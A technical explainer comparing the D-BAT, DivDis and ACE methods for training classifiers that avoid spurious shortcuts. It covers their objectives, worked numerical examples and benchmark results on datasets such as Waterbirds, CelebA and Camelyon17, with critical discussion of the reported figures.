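The 2022 experiments compared D-BAT with ERM on three datasets with complete correlation and three without. Two of the completely correlated datasets are the joined-image sets. The third, Colored-MNIST, contains coloured handwritten digits. Each digit always has its own colour in the source data but a random colour at test time. Colour is the simpler feature, and guessing would give 10% accuracy.

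Each method trained two networks. The table gives the test accuracy of the better one, in per cent, with the standard deviation over three to six repetitions. The unlabelled inputs came from the same distribution as the test data in the first pair of columns and from a different one in the second.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | ERM | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
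| Colored-MNIST | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 90.2 ± 3.7 | 27.1 ± 2.8 | 90.1 ± 1.9 |
| MNIST–Fashion-MNIST | 52.9 ± 0.1 | 94.8 ± 0.3 | 52.9 ± 0.1 | 89.0 ± 0.6 |
| MNIST–CIFAR | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 58.0 ± 0.6 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 88.7 ± 0.2 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 ± 1.0 | 51.1 ± 0.7 | 51.7 ± 0.6 | 51.7 ± 0.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.3 | 80.3 ± 0.4 | 88.8 ± 1.4 |

D-BAT's gains were largest under complete correlation, where ERM was close to guessing. On MNIST–CIFAR, D-BAT still misclassified more than a quarter of the photographs. This may be partly because the network, LeNet, is small, and telling cars from trucks is harder than telling coats from dresses.

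Of the other results, the one on Camelyon17 is the most impressive because D-BAT raised accuracy by almost 13 points on a dataset with no planted shortcut. D-BAT also outperformed many established methods on Camelyon17, although Pagliardini and colleagues took those methods' scores from another paper instead of rerunning them. The best weight α on the agreement penalty was 10⁻⁶, the smallest of the six values they tried.

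The gain on Waterbirds was small, and there was no clear gain on Office-Home. D-BAT beat ERM on Office-Home by 0.7 points, less than the 1.3-point difference between the two ERM figures, which come from tests on the same real-world pictures.

Averaging the two D-BAT hypotheses gave 87.5% accuracy on Waterbirds and 91.9% on Camelyon17, both lower than using the better hypothesis alone. On Office-Home, the average was slightly more accurate than the better hypothesis, at 52.7%, but an average of two ERM networks reached 52.0%.

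### Unlabelled data that differ from the test data

A developer may not have unlabelled inputs from where the model will be used. In the second set of runs, Pagliardini and colleagues kept the same kind of test data where they could and changed the unlabelled data. For the joined images, they paired the digits with classes that appear in neither the source nor the test data, such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. For Camelyon17 they used tissue from a different hospital, and for Office-Home they used art.

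For Colored-MNIST, they removed the digits 5 to 9 from the source and test data and used them, in random colours, as the unlabelled data. Guessing among the remaining five digits gives 20% accuracy, so the 90.1% isn't directly comparable with the 90.2% on all ten digits.

D-BAT still beat ERM on every dataset in this set except Office-Home. A frog has no correct label in a car-or-truck task, but it can still discourage f₂ from using the digit. If f₁ predicts "car" for an image of a zero above a frog, f₂ has to predict "truck", which it can't do consistently if it uses the digit as f₁ does. f₂ must then learn about cars and trucks from the source labels. However, accuracy on MNIST–CIFAR was only 58.0%, 8 points above guessing, compared with 73.3% when the unlabelled images contained cars and trucks.

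### How the best hypothesis was chosen

The accuracies in the table depend on labelled validation data, which Pagliardini and colleagues used to tune α and to pick the better of the two hypotheses. For Colored-MNIST and the joined images, the spurious feature was random in the validation data, as in the test data. The Office-Home validation pictures came from the real-world domain, like the test pictures. The Waterbirds validation photographs were evenly split by background, like the test photographs, and also served as the unlabelled data. Camelyon17 was the exception, with validation and test data from different hospitals.

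The results therefore show that one of D-BAT's two hypotheses was often good, and that labelled data resembling the target data could be used to identify it. ERM also used such data to choose between its two networks, but it had no α to tune. A developer with only source labels would find it harder to choose, because under complete correlation both hypotheses can fit those labels perfectly.

### When neither feature is clearly simpler

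D-BAT's second hypothesis can isolate one feature only if its first does. The theorem assumes that f₁ has learned c alone, which is plausible if c is much simpler than s. If neither feature is simpler, f₁ may use both. In the theorem's setting, the straight boundary farthest from the two kinds of source input passes through the two kinds of conflicting input. If f₁ learned this boundary, it would give both labels a probability of 0.5 on every conflicting input. The agreement loss would then be 0.69 whatever f₂ predicted, so it would not push f₂ to learn either feature on its own. With real images, f₁ might label some conflicting inputs by one feature and some by the other, and f₂ could disagree by using the other feature on each input.

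Daniels and colleagues found evidence of this weakness in 2025, when they compared D-BAT, DivDis and their own method, ACE, on six datasets with complete correlation. They measured how well the hypotheses learned both the intended and the spurious feature. D-BAT's median accuracy was low across the mix rates they tried. They think this was probably because the two features were equally or almost equally simple in some of the datasets.

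Their test on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where the bird and background labels are not perfectly correlated, supports the same conclusion. D-BAT averaged 60.2% on the bird label, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points, while ERM averaged 84.7%. Daniels and colleagues then trained one hypothesis on background labels and the other on bird labels, and D-BAT's accuracy on the bird label rose to 89.6%. They suggest that this improved because the first hypothesis had learned a cleaner background rule for the second to disagree with.

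The 60.2% is hard to reconcile with the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported on the same dataset. Daniels and colleagues were testing D-BAT as a rival to their own method, and they tuned it without target labels. They used an α of 0.15, against 0.0001 in the original experiment, and trained for 5 epochs in total, split between the two networks, compared with 300 for Pagliardini and colleagues. They also acknowledge that their way of tuning α isn't well suited to D-BAT, which usually works best with much smaller values. Some of the gap may therefore come from these settings.

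## Rewarding statistically independent predictions

D-BAT's agreement loss is lowest when the second hypothesis contradicts the first on every unlabelled input. DivDis instead penalises statistical dependence, so its penalty is lowest when one hypothesis's prediction gives no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues first posted the DivDis paper in February 2022 and revised it a year later. The figures below are from the revised version, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

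### Why contradiction is not enough

Suppose f₁ labels target photographs by their background. A second hypothesis that can tell target photographs from source ones could reverse f₁'s answer on every target photograph. The two would disagree completely but, as Lee and colleagues point out, rely on the same input features.

A hypothesis that uses the animal behaves differently. Take a target set with one photograph of each kind:

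| Target photograph | Background rule | Reversed background rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Camel | Cow |
| Cow on sand | Camel | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on grass | Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Cow | Camel |

If we know that the background rule labels a photograph "cow", we also know that the reversed rule labels it "camel". But we learn nothing about the animal rule's label, which is "cow" for one of the two photographs on grass and "camel" for the other. The background and animal rules are therefore statistically independent on this set, and they disagree on half of it.

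### Mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how far two sets of predictions are from independence. Let p(a, b) be the share of target inputs that f₁ labels a and f₂ labels b, and let p₁(a) and p₂(b) be the shares that each hypothesis gives those labels overall. Then

$$I(f_1; f_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares p(a, b) and the shares we would see if the hypotheses were independent. It is zero when they are independent and positive otherwise.

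With two labels, each of which both hypotheses give to half of the target inputs, the mutual information depends only on the share d of inputs on which they disagree:

$$I = (1-d)\ln\left[2(1-d)\right] + d\,\ln(2d)$$

| Share of inputs on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The penalty is as large for a pair of hypotheses that always disagree as for a pair that always agree. DivDis therefore does not reward a hypothesis for reversing every answer another one gives.

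The penalty can also discourage the pair that a developer wants. In the earlier set of 100 target photographs, the animal and background rules disagree on 25. If each rule labels about half of the photographs "cow", their mutual information is about 0.13, and the hypotheses could lower it by disagreeing on 25 more. Daniels and colleagues prove that two intended rules C₁ and C₂ reach zero mutual information only at one mix rate,

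$$r^* = P(C_1=0)\,P(C_2=1) + P(C_1=1)\,P(C_2=0)$$

Two rules with statistically independent predictions disagree on half of the photographs if each rule gives both labels equally often. If each rule labels only 20% of the photographs "cow", they disagree on a fraction 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Independence doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis uses a meaningful feature, either. A network that could recognise target photographs might label the bright ones "cow" and the dark ones "camel". If brightness were unrelated to the background, this hypothesis would be independent of the background rule and no better than guessing. Daniels and colleagues list disagreement based on unrelated features as a limitation of their method, and DivDis shares it.

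### The full objective

DivDis adds two penalties to the source loss. For K hypotheses, each an output head on one shared network, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_S(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i<j} I(f_i; f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_i \,\|\, p_0\right)$$

The first two terms are the common objective with mutual information as the agreement term. In the third term, pᵢ is the proportion of target inputs to which head i gives each label, and p₀ is the proportions the developer chooses in advance. These can be the source label proportions if the developer expects the target proportions to be about the same.

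The third term is needed because a head can become independent of another by ignoring its input. If f₂ labels every target photograph "cow", its predictions carry no information about f₁'s, so the mutual information is zero. When p₀ is half cows and half camels, the label-proportion term for this head is ln 2, or 0.69. The table gives both penalties for several kinds of second head, assuming that the first head is confident and labels half the target photographs "cow".

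| Second head's predictions on the target data | Mutual information | Label-proportion term |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first head's | 0.69 | 0 |
| Opposite of the first head's | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always "cow" | 0 | 0.69 |
| Independent of the first head's, half "cow" | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of 0.5 for both labels, always | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a gap in the objective. DivDis computes these quantities from predicted probabilities, so a head that is completely unsure about every target photograph incurs neither penalty. If two heads always favour the same label, just lowering both heads' confidence from 1 to 0.9 cuts their mutual information from 0.69 to 0.22 without changing any labels. Daniels and colleagues note that DivDis has no term that rewards confident predictions, and connect this with its relatively poor accuracy at learning both rules on realistic datasets.

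The label-proportion term is optional. Removing it lowered DivDis's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC from 82.4% to 77.5%. When Lee and colleagues varied the proportion p₀ on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, the exact value mattered little, and worst-group accuracy was still close to 80% at p₀ = 0.1.

### One training step

With two heads, a training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source photographs and a batch of unlabelled target photographs.
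2. Pass both batches through the shared network and then through each head, which outputs probabilities for "cow" and "camel".
3. Compute each head's loss on the source labels.
4. For each target photograph, multiply the two heads' probabilities for each of the four pairs of labels. Average these products over the batch to estimate p(a, b), and average each head's own probabilities to estimate its label proportions.
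5. Compute the mutual information and the label-proportion terms from these averages.
6. Add the weighted terms and update the shared network and both heads together.

A training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary ERM step, because the network processes two batches instead of one. Extra heads add little to either, since each is only a final layer. In one small experiment, going from two heads to four raised the number of parameters from 3,428 to 3,496. D-BAT, by contrast, needs a new network for each hypothesis.

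The target batch can't be too small because mutual information, unlike D-BAT's loss, can't be computed one input at a time. If the batch contained a single photograph, the estimate of p(a, b) would equal the product of the two heads' probabilities, so the mutual information would be zero whatever they predicted. Daniels and colleagues used 64 target inputs per batch when they tested DivDis on images.

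A developer who reuses a published value of λ₁ should also check how the code averages the penalty. The paper's formula counts each pair of heads twice, so with two heads the penalty is 2I. The code in its appendix averages over a two-by-two grid in which three of the four entries are zero, so the penalty is I/4.

### Points on a plane

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on points in a square. Source points with label 0 filled the upper-left quarter, and those with label 1 filled the lower-right quarter. The horizontal and vertical axes both separate these points perfectly, as does any line through the centre that slopes up to the right. The target points covered the whole square, and the true boundary was the vertical axis.

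For roughly the first 100 training steps, the two heads learned similar boundaries and their mutual information rose. It then fell as their boundaries diverged, until one head depended on the horizontal position and the other on the vertical. The better head was much more accurate than ERM on the target points. DivDis also recovered both boundaries when Lee and colleagues added noise that made the true rule slightly imperfect on the source data, and so harder to learn than the other rule.

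They then trained 20 heads, each a linear classifier. Together the heads spanned the range of lines that fit the source data, including the diagonal. The heads could not all have been independent of one another, because among these lines only the horizontal and vertical axes give classifiers that disagree on half of the square. The penalty spread the heads out but left most of the 190 pairs dependent.

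The result that Benoit and colleagues proved for D-BAT on this square also covers DivDis's loss. The first hypothesis is again the spurious rule, whose boundary here is the horizontal axis. When the target points fill the whole square, DivDis's loss selects the true boundary, which is vertical. When they lie only in the two quarters where the rules conflict, it selects the diagonal, which agrees with each rule on half of the points. D-BAT's loss selects the true boundary only when the target points are confined to those two quarters.

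### Results under complete correlation

In the main image and text experiments, Lee and colleagues trained two heads and used up to 16 labelled target inputs to choose between them. On Waterbirds-CC, the chosen head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary two-member ensemble. Using target labels to choose the better ensemble member barely helped, so almost all of the difference came from training the heads to be independent.

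The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on this and other completely correlated datasets. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis without the label-proportion term | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 47.1 ± 8.9 | 77.5 ± 4.7 | 82.4 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA-CC, open mouth and lipstick | 57.0 ± 5.8 | 59.3 ± 2.6 | 85.9 ± 1.0 | 85.6 ± 1.1 |
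| CelebA-CC, attractive and smiling | 41.1 ± 2.6 | 61.3 ± 2.3 | 69.3 ± 1.9 | 68.5 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA-CC, wavy hair and high cheekbones | 71.9 ± 2.6 | 83.7 ± 0.8 | 62.0 ± 2.6 | 67.1 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA-CC, heavy make-up and big lips | 23.0 ± 1.4 | 21.7 ± 1.5 | 67.4 ± 1.8 | 73.5 ± 2.6 |
| MultiNLI-CC | 22.8 ± 2.5 | 39.8 ± 1.4 | 67.6 ± 4.0 | 71.5 ± 2.5 |

DivDis beat ERM and Group DRO on five of the six tasks, but was less accurate than ERM on wavy hair. The comparison favours DivDis because the other two methods don't use unlabelled target data and were designed for incomplete correlation. Lee and colleagues call these methods naive points of comparison. ERM's 7.0% on Waterbirds-CC may also be unusually low, since Benoit and colleagues later measured 30.1%.

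On MNIST–CIFAR, DivDis classified over 75% of the target images correctly by vehicle, while ERM and Group DRO did no better than guessing. The target images paired digits and vehicles at random, and this balance suits mutual information. ERM caught up as Lee and colleagues included more exceptions in the source data, as we would expect once the labels are enough to rule out the digit as the basis for classification.

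A harder version of this test joined four pictures into one image: an MNIST digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR photograph. Each picture predicted the source label perfectly. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% on the digit, 75.1% on the house number, 66.1% on the clothing and 53.4% on the photograph, where guessing gives 50%. An upper-bound classifier reached 68.7% on the photographs, so they were learnable. Rewarding independence reduced the effect of simplicity bias on the features of intermediate difficulty, but the heads learned little about the photographs.

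### Medical images

On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on patches from a new hospital. NoisyStudent, which trains a network on its own predicted labels for unlabelled data, was the next best method in the comparison, with 86.7%. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods. D-BAT has two scores on this benchmark, one above 90.4% and one below, so these results don't establish whether DivDis or D-BAT is better.

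Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on CXR-14, a large collection of chest X-rays in which the drain is a spurious feature for a collapsed lung. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For diseased patients without a drain, AUC rose from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with DivDis. For those with a drain, it barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902.

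This gain is small, but the spurious feature occurred naturally, and the improvement came on the untreated patients for whom a diagnosis is most useful. The experiment required knowing which X-rays showed a drain, because Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled X-rays so that half of them did. A hospital that had not recorded drains couldn't have built this set.

### The weak result on CelebA

DivDis is less impressive on the ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, where the source data contain some exceptions. Lee and colleagues compared it with Just Train Twice, which trains one model, then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Choosing settings for such methods usually requires group labels, which record both the intended label and the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after tuning on worst-group accuracy and after tuning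 on average accuracy, which needs no group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| DivDis | 85.6 | 81.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

Without group labels, DivDis did better on both datasets. With group labels, it did about as well as Just Train Twice on Waterbirds but 26 points worse on CelebA. Two other established methods also beat it on CelebA, scoring 64.4% and 77.2%. A developer who has group labels for a dataset like CelebA would do better with one of these other methods.

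One possible cause is that hair colour and gender are far from independent in CelebA, where blond men are very rare. If the unlabelled faces are similar, a hair classifier and a gender classifier would have positive mutual information, so the penalty would discourage the heads from learning that pair. In the evenly split Waterbirds validation set, the bird and background rules are independent. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also found that average source accuracy correlated closely with worst-group target accuracy across settings, which suggests that DivDis might need only source labels for tuning.

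### Later tests by other researchers

Benoit and colleagues reran DivDis in 2023 with the original code. On Waterbirds-CC, the better head had a worst-group accuracy of 70.5% ± 4.7, about 12 points lower than originally reported. They turned off data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and used a standard copy of the dataset instead of rebuilding it from scratch, as Lee and colleagues had. Either change could explain part of the gap. DivDis still beat ERM by 40 points, but it was not clearly better than D-BAT, which scored 67.7% ± 3.2 in the same test.

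Both results depended on a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Benoit and colleagues started the same network from random weights, DivDis's worst-group accuracy fell to 25.0%. The penalty can make two heads independent, but this seems useful only if at least one head has access to good features for recognising birds.

In the 2025 comparison by Daniels and colleagues, DivDis performed better at a mix rate of 0.5 than at lower or higher rates, as their proof would suggest. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 67.7% ± 8.1, against 51.1% ± 10.2 for ERM. Lee and colleagues had reported a much higher 81.0% for DivDis, even without group labels, but Daniels and colleagues trained only briefly and tuned without target labels, as they had with D-BAT.

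They also measured how well the heads had separated the two rules. With bird labels alone, DivDis produced one head that labelled birds with 91.0% accuracy on average, but the best accuracy on the background was only 72.9%. When they trained one head directly on background labels, background accuracy rose to 92.4%, so the network could represent the background rule that the second head had only partly learned.

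## Rewarding disagreement on selected inputs only

D-BAT rewards disagreement on every target input. DivDis favours pairs of hypotheses that disagree on about half of the target inputs when both labels are equally common. ACE lets the developer set the minimum share of target inputs on which the hypotheses should disagree. At each training step, it picks the target inputs on which the hypotheses are closest to confident disagreement and pushes their answers further apart on those inputs only.

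### Concept extrapolation

ACE grew out of work on *concept extrapolation* by Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded Aligned AI. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described *model splintering* as the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal in new circumstances. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to cover those circumstances, as physicists did with energy after relativity. A concept may have one obvious extension (a car in a new colour is still a car) or several possible ones.

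One of Armstrong's examples is a classifier trained on smiling faces with "happy" written across them and unsmiling faces with "sad". *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a dataset that Aligned AI made from this example. The word matches the expression in every labelled image, but the unlabelled images include all four combinations of word and expression. An algorithm should learn one classifier for the expression and another for the text, then have a person choose the intended one.

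In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman re-created an apocryphal story about a tank detector that learned to detect the weather. They trained an image model on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It separated the training photographs perfectly but failed on unlabelled photographs in which brightness was less closely tied to tanks. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier, and the two photographs on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that the first relied on brightness. They published pictures instead of accuracy figures and left the details of the method to a later paper.

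Aligned AI was using the name ACE for a game-playing agent by September 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Daniels and colleagues, including Armstrong, published the classification algorithm in September 2025.

### One classifier for each concept

Daniels and colleagues call their goal *diverse generalization*. Suppose F concepts, C₁ to C_F, all give the correct label for every source input. The aim is to train F hypotheses that match them on the target data:

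$$\left(f_1(x),\dots,f_F(x)\right) = \left(C_1(x),\dots,C_F(x)\right) \quad \text{for } x \sim p_T$$

It doesn't matter which hypothesis learns which concept. For the cows and camels, one hypothesis should classify every target photograph by the animal and the other by the background. A good background classifier counts as a success, because the labels don't indicate that the developer wanted the animal.

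Disagreement is only a means to this goal. If the two rules conflict on 25% of the target photographs, the hypotheses should disagree on exactly those photographs. Any further disagreement would mean that at least one hypothesis was not following its rule.

### The algorithm

A *disagreement group* is a combination of labels in which the hypotheses do not all agree. Two hypotheses with labels 0 and 1 have two groups, (0,1) and (1,0). Three hypotheses have six, since only (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) count as agreement, and the number roughly doubles with each further hypothesis. Daniels and colleagues trained two hypotheses in all their experiments, as two heads on a shared network.

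The developer chooses a lower bound on the mix rate. In the basic version, the bound is divided equally between the groups. If r̄_g is the bound for group g and a batch contains N target inputs, a training step works as follows:

1. Compute each head's loss on a batch of labelled source inputs.
2. Compute both heads' probabilities for each target input in the batch.
3. Score each target input for each group. For the group (a, b), the score is p₁(a)p₂(b), the probability of drawing label a from the first head and b from the second.
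4. For each group, select the k_g inputs with the highest scores, where k_g is N × r̄_g rounded down.
5. Treat the group's labels as the true labels of the selected inputs, and compute the ordinary classification loss of each head on them.
6. Add this loss, with a weight, to the source loss and update the network.

The next batch gets a new selection, so an input that was treated as (0,1) at one step may be ignored at the next. In the simplified form that Daniels and colleagues use in their proofs, the loss on the target inputs is

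$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\;\sum_{(a,b)} m_{ab}(x)\left[-\log p_1(a) - \log p_2(b)\right]$$

where the inner sum runs over the two disagreement groups and m_ab(x) is 1 if x is among the inputs selected for group (a, b) and 0 otherwise. This loss takes the place of the agreement term A_T in the common objective.

The developer does not need to know the exact mix rate. If the rules conflict on more inputs than the bound requires, ACE selects only some of those inputs, and the rest add nothing to the loss.

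Selecting within small batches can force ACE to assign conflicting labels to inputs on which the rules agree. In the image and text experiments, each batch held 64 target inputs, so a bound of 0.1 on both groups together selects six. If the true mix rate is also 0.1, about 37% of random batches contain fewer than six conflicting inputs. The proofs avoid this problem by selecting from the whole target set at once, but in practice it is a reason to set the bound somewhat below the suspected mix rate.

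### One update on ten photographs

Let label 0 be "cow" and label 1 be "camel". Suppose a batch has ten target photographs and the bound is 0.2, or 0.1 per group, so ACE selects one photograph for each group. Early in training, both heads rely mostly on the background, but the second has started to use the animal slightly.

| Photograph | f₁'s probability for "cow" | f₂'s probability for "cow" | Score for (cow, camel) | Score for (camel, cow) |
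|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2. Cow on grass | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 3. Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 4. Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5. Camel on sand | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 6. Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 7. Cow on sand | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 | **0.32** |
| 8. Cow on sand | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 9. Camel on grass | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.36** | 0.06 |
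| 10. Camel on grass | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Both heads still favour the same label on each of the ten photographs, but photographs 9 and 7, where the background and animal rules conflict, have the highest scores. ACE therefore trains f₁ to label photograph 9 "cow" and f₂ to label it "camel". For photograph 7, it trains f₁ towards "camel" and f₂ towards "cow".

The loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 = 1.02 on photograph 9 and −ln 0.8 − ln 0.4 = 1.14 on photograph 7. The further a head's probability for the assigned label falls below 1, the more the loss changes that head. The second head gives its assigned label a probability of 0.4 on both photographs, a gap of 0.6, while the first head's gaps are only 0.1 and 0.2. Most of the change therefore happens in f₂, which moves towards using the animal, while f₁ becomes slightly more confident about the background.

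If f₂ learns something about camels from photograph 9, it should also give "cow" a lower probability on photograph 10. That photograph then becomes more likely to be selected in a later batch. This process can turn a slight initial difference into a consistent second rule.

On the same batch, D-BAT's loss is 1.71 for photograph 1, an ordinary cow on grass, and 0.87 for photograph 9. The larger penalty therefore falls on a photograph to which ACE gives no weight. The source labels train f₂ to predict "cow" on such photographs, so D-BAT's disagreement term works against its source-label term.

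### Raising the bound during training

Early in training, the scores partly reflect the heads' random starting weights, so a large selection would contain many wrongly assigned labels. Daniels and colleagues therefore start the bound at zero and raise it by the same amount after each pass through the data. Work on *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own predictions, uses similar schedules because early mistakes can otherwise reinforce themselves.

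They tested the schedule by removing it. With a final bound of 0.5, the schedule substantially improved results when the true mix rate was low, but with a final bound of 0.1 it helped only modestly. This difference makes sense if the schedule also protects against a bound that is too high, since it lets ACE spend part of its training with a bound below the true mix rate. The image models trained for only five passes and the text models for two, so the bound rose quite coarsely.

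### When one kind of conflict is rare

Dividing the bound equally works badly if the two kinds of conflict are not equally common. When half of the target inputs conflict, the more realistic datasets divide as follows:

| Dataset | More common conflict | Share of target data | Rarer conflict | Share of target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Landbirds on water | 40% | Waterbirds on land | 10% |
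| CelebA-CC | Dark-haired women | 49% | Blond men | 1% |
| MultiNLI-CC, two labels | Contradictions without negation words | 47% | Other pairs with negation words | 3% |

A batch of 64 CelebA faces contains fewer than one blond man on average. A total bound of 0.1 would still require three inputs from that group in every batch, and a bound of 0.5 would require 16. Most of the selected faces would not be of blond men, and ACE would train the heads on the wrong labels for those faces.

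For these datasets, Daniels and colleagues set one bound for all conflicts together, so most of the selected CelebA faces can be dark-haired women. They keep separate bounds for the joined images and the points on a plane, where the two kinds of conflict are equally common. Each version performed significantly better on the type of dataset it was used for.

The developer therefore needs some idea of how the conflicts divide between the two directions, as well as how common they are. A pooled bound is also easier to satisfy, because the hypotheses can meet it by disagreeing in only one direction. Sometimes the developer knows that only one direction is possible and can drop the other group, as Daniels and colleagues did when they applied ACE to language models.

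### Why ACE uses hard labels

ACE assigns each head a definite label for each selected input, as self-training methods do, rather than rewarding the heads for any difference between their probabilities. The loss on such a label is lowest when the head gives it a probability of 1.

This affects where each head's decision boundary lies, which is where the head gives both labels a probability of 0.5. If the boundary passes close to a selected input, the head is unsure about that input and the loss is high, so training moves the boundary away. The boundary settles more easily in a region with few inputs. Self-training relies on the *cluster assumption*, that inputs form clusters whose members share a label and that regions with few inputs separate the classes.

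Ordinary self-training could make a shortcut worse, because a classifier that relies on the background would train on its own mistakes. Daniels and colleagues note that *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proved that self-training can improve robustness to spurious features under certain conditions, but that the proof assumes the initial classifier already favours the intended feature. ACE doesn't need this assumption in the same form, because it assigns the two heads opposite labels.

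Hard labels also make it easier to train both hypotheses at once. Suppose both heads have learned an even mix of the animal and the background, so they give "cow" a probability of 0.5 on every conflicting photograph. D-BAT's loss then has no gradient on those photographs. DivDis's penalties have none either if each head gives the two labels equally often overall. ACE's loss still pushes the heads in opposite directions on each selected photograph, and small random differences between the heads can determine which head learns which rule.

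D-BAT's frozen first hypothesis can't improve once the second starts training. With ACE, the second head can help separate the features in the first.

### Are human concepts separated by gaps?

The argument for hard labels depends on the intended boundary passing through a sparse region of the target data. This is plausible for cows and camels, since few animals look like something between the two. It clearly holds for the joined images, because the digit is always a zero or a one and the vehicle is always a car or a truck.

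The assumption that few points lie near the true boundary did not hold in Lee and colleagues' test, which used points on a plane that were as dense there as anywhere else. Daniels and colleagues borrowed this test but replaced the even spread with a tight cluster in the middle of each quarter because, they explain, this more closely resembles binary features separated by low-density regions. Success on the altered test therefore can't show that ACE would find the same boundaries without the gaps between clusters.

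Hair colour is harder than either of these examples because it varies continuously from blond through brown to black, so many faces lie near any boundary between "blond" and "dark". People drew their boundary for a purpose, and a method that looks for gaps won't necessarily put one in the same place. The same would be true of a diagnosis that depends on whether a measurement exceeds a threshold.

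Armstrong made a related point about human rights in his interview with Filan. He thinks they have been relatively easy to extend because there is a fairly clear division between humans and everything else. The fiercest disputes concern ambiguous cases such as embryos. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, he suggested, the concept would be more complicated to apply. On this account, a concept may seem to have a natural boundary only because few intermediate cases happen to exist.

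How the unlabelled data is collected also affects which gaps exist. Armstrong's example is a set of images with one digit above another, labelled "zero" when both digits are zeros and "one" when both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to predict the label. Armstrong told Filan that treating only two classifiers as important is a human judgement. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one separate the top-digit feature from the bottom-digit feature. Images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another would separate different features.

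Choosing the target data can therefore partly substitute for knowing about human concepts. A developer who collects photographs of cows on sand creates a cluster that a background classifier and an animal classifier treat differently. But the collection may contain other clusters. If half of the photographs come from a night-time camera, the difference between day and night could be larger than the difference between cows and camels.

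### Waterbirds with some exceptions

ACE was designed for complete correlation, and Daniels and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed D-BAT and DivDis on their completely correlated datasets. They also tested it on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where some labelled source photographs show a bird against a mismatched background. A classifier that always follows the background gets these photographs wrong, so the source loss penalises it.

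They trained both heads on the bird labels, keeping the lower bound fixed throughout, and then measured accuracy on the bird and on the background. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. The numbers in "ACE 0.5" and "ACE 0.1" are the values of the lower bound.

| Method | Bird label, average | Background label, average | Bird label, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
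| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE 0.5 had the highest worst-group accuracy, but it led DivDis by 3.2 points, and DivDis's standard deviation was 8.1. Daniels and colleagues call ACE's worst-group accuracy substantially higher, which these figures don't really support. ACE 0.5 does appear to have been more consistent from run to run.

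The difference is much clearer on the background label, where ACE 0.5 beat DivDis by almost 18 points, with small spreads for both methods. ACE came much closer to diverse generalisation, in which one head learns the bird and another learns the background. This helps most when developers don't yet know which rule they want, and less when they only need a bird classifier.

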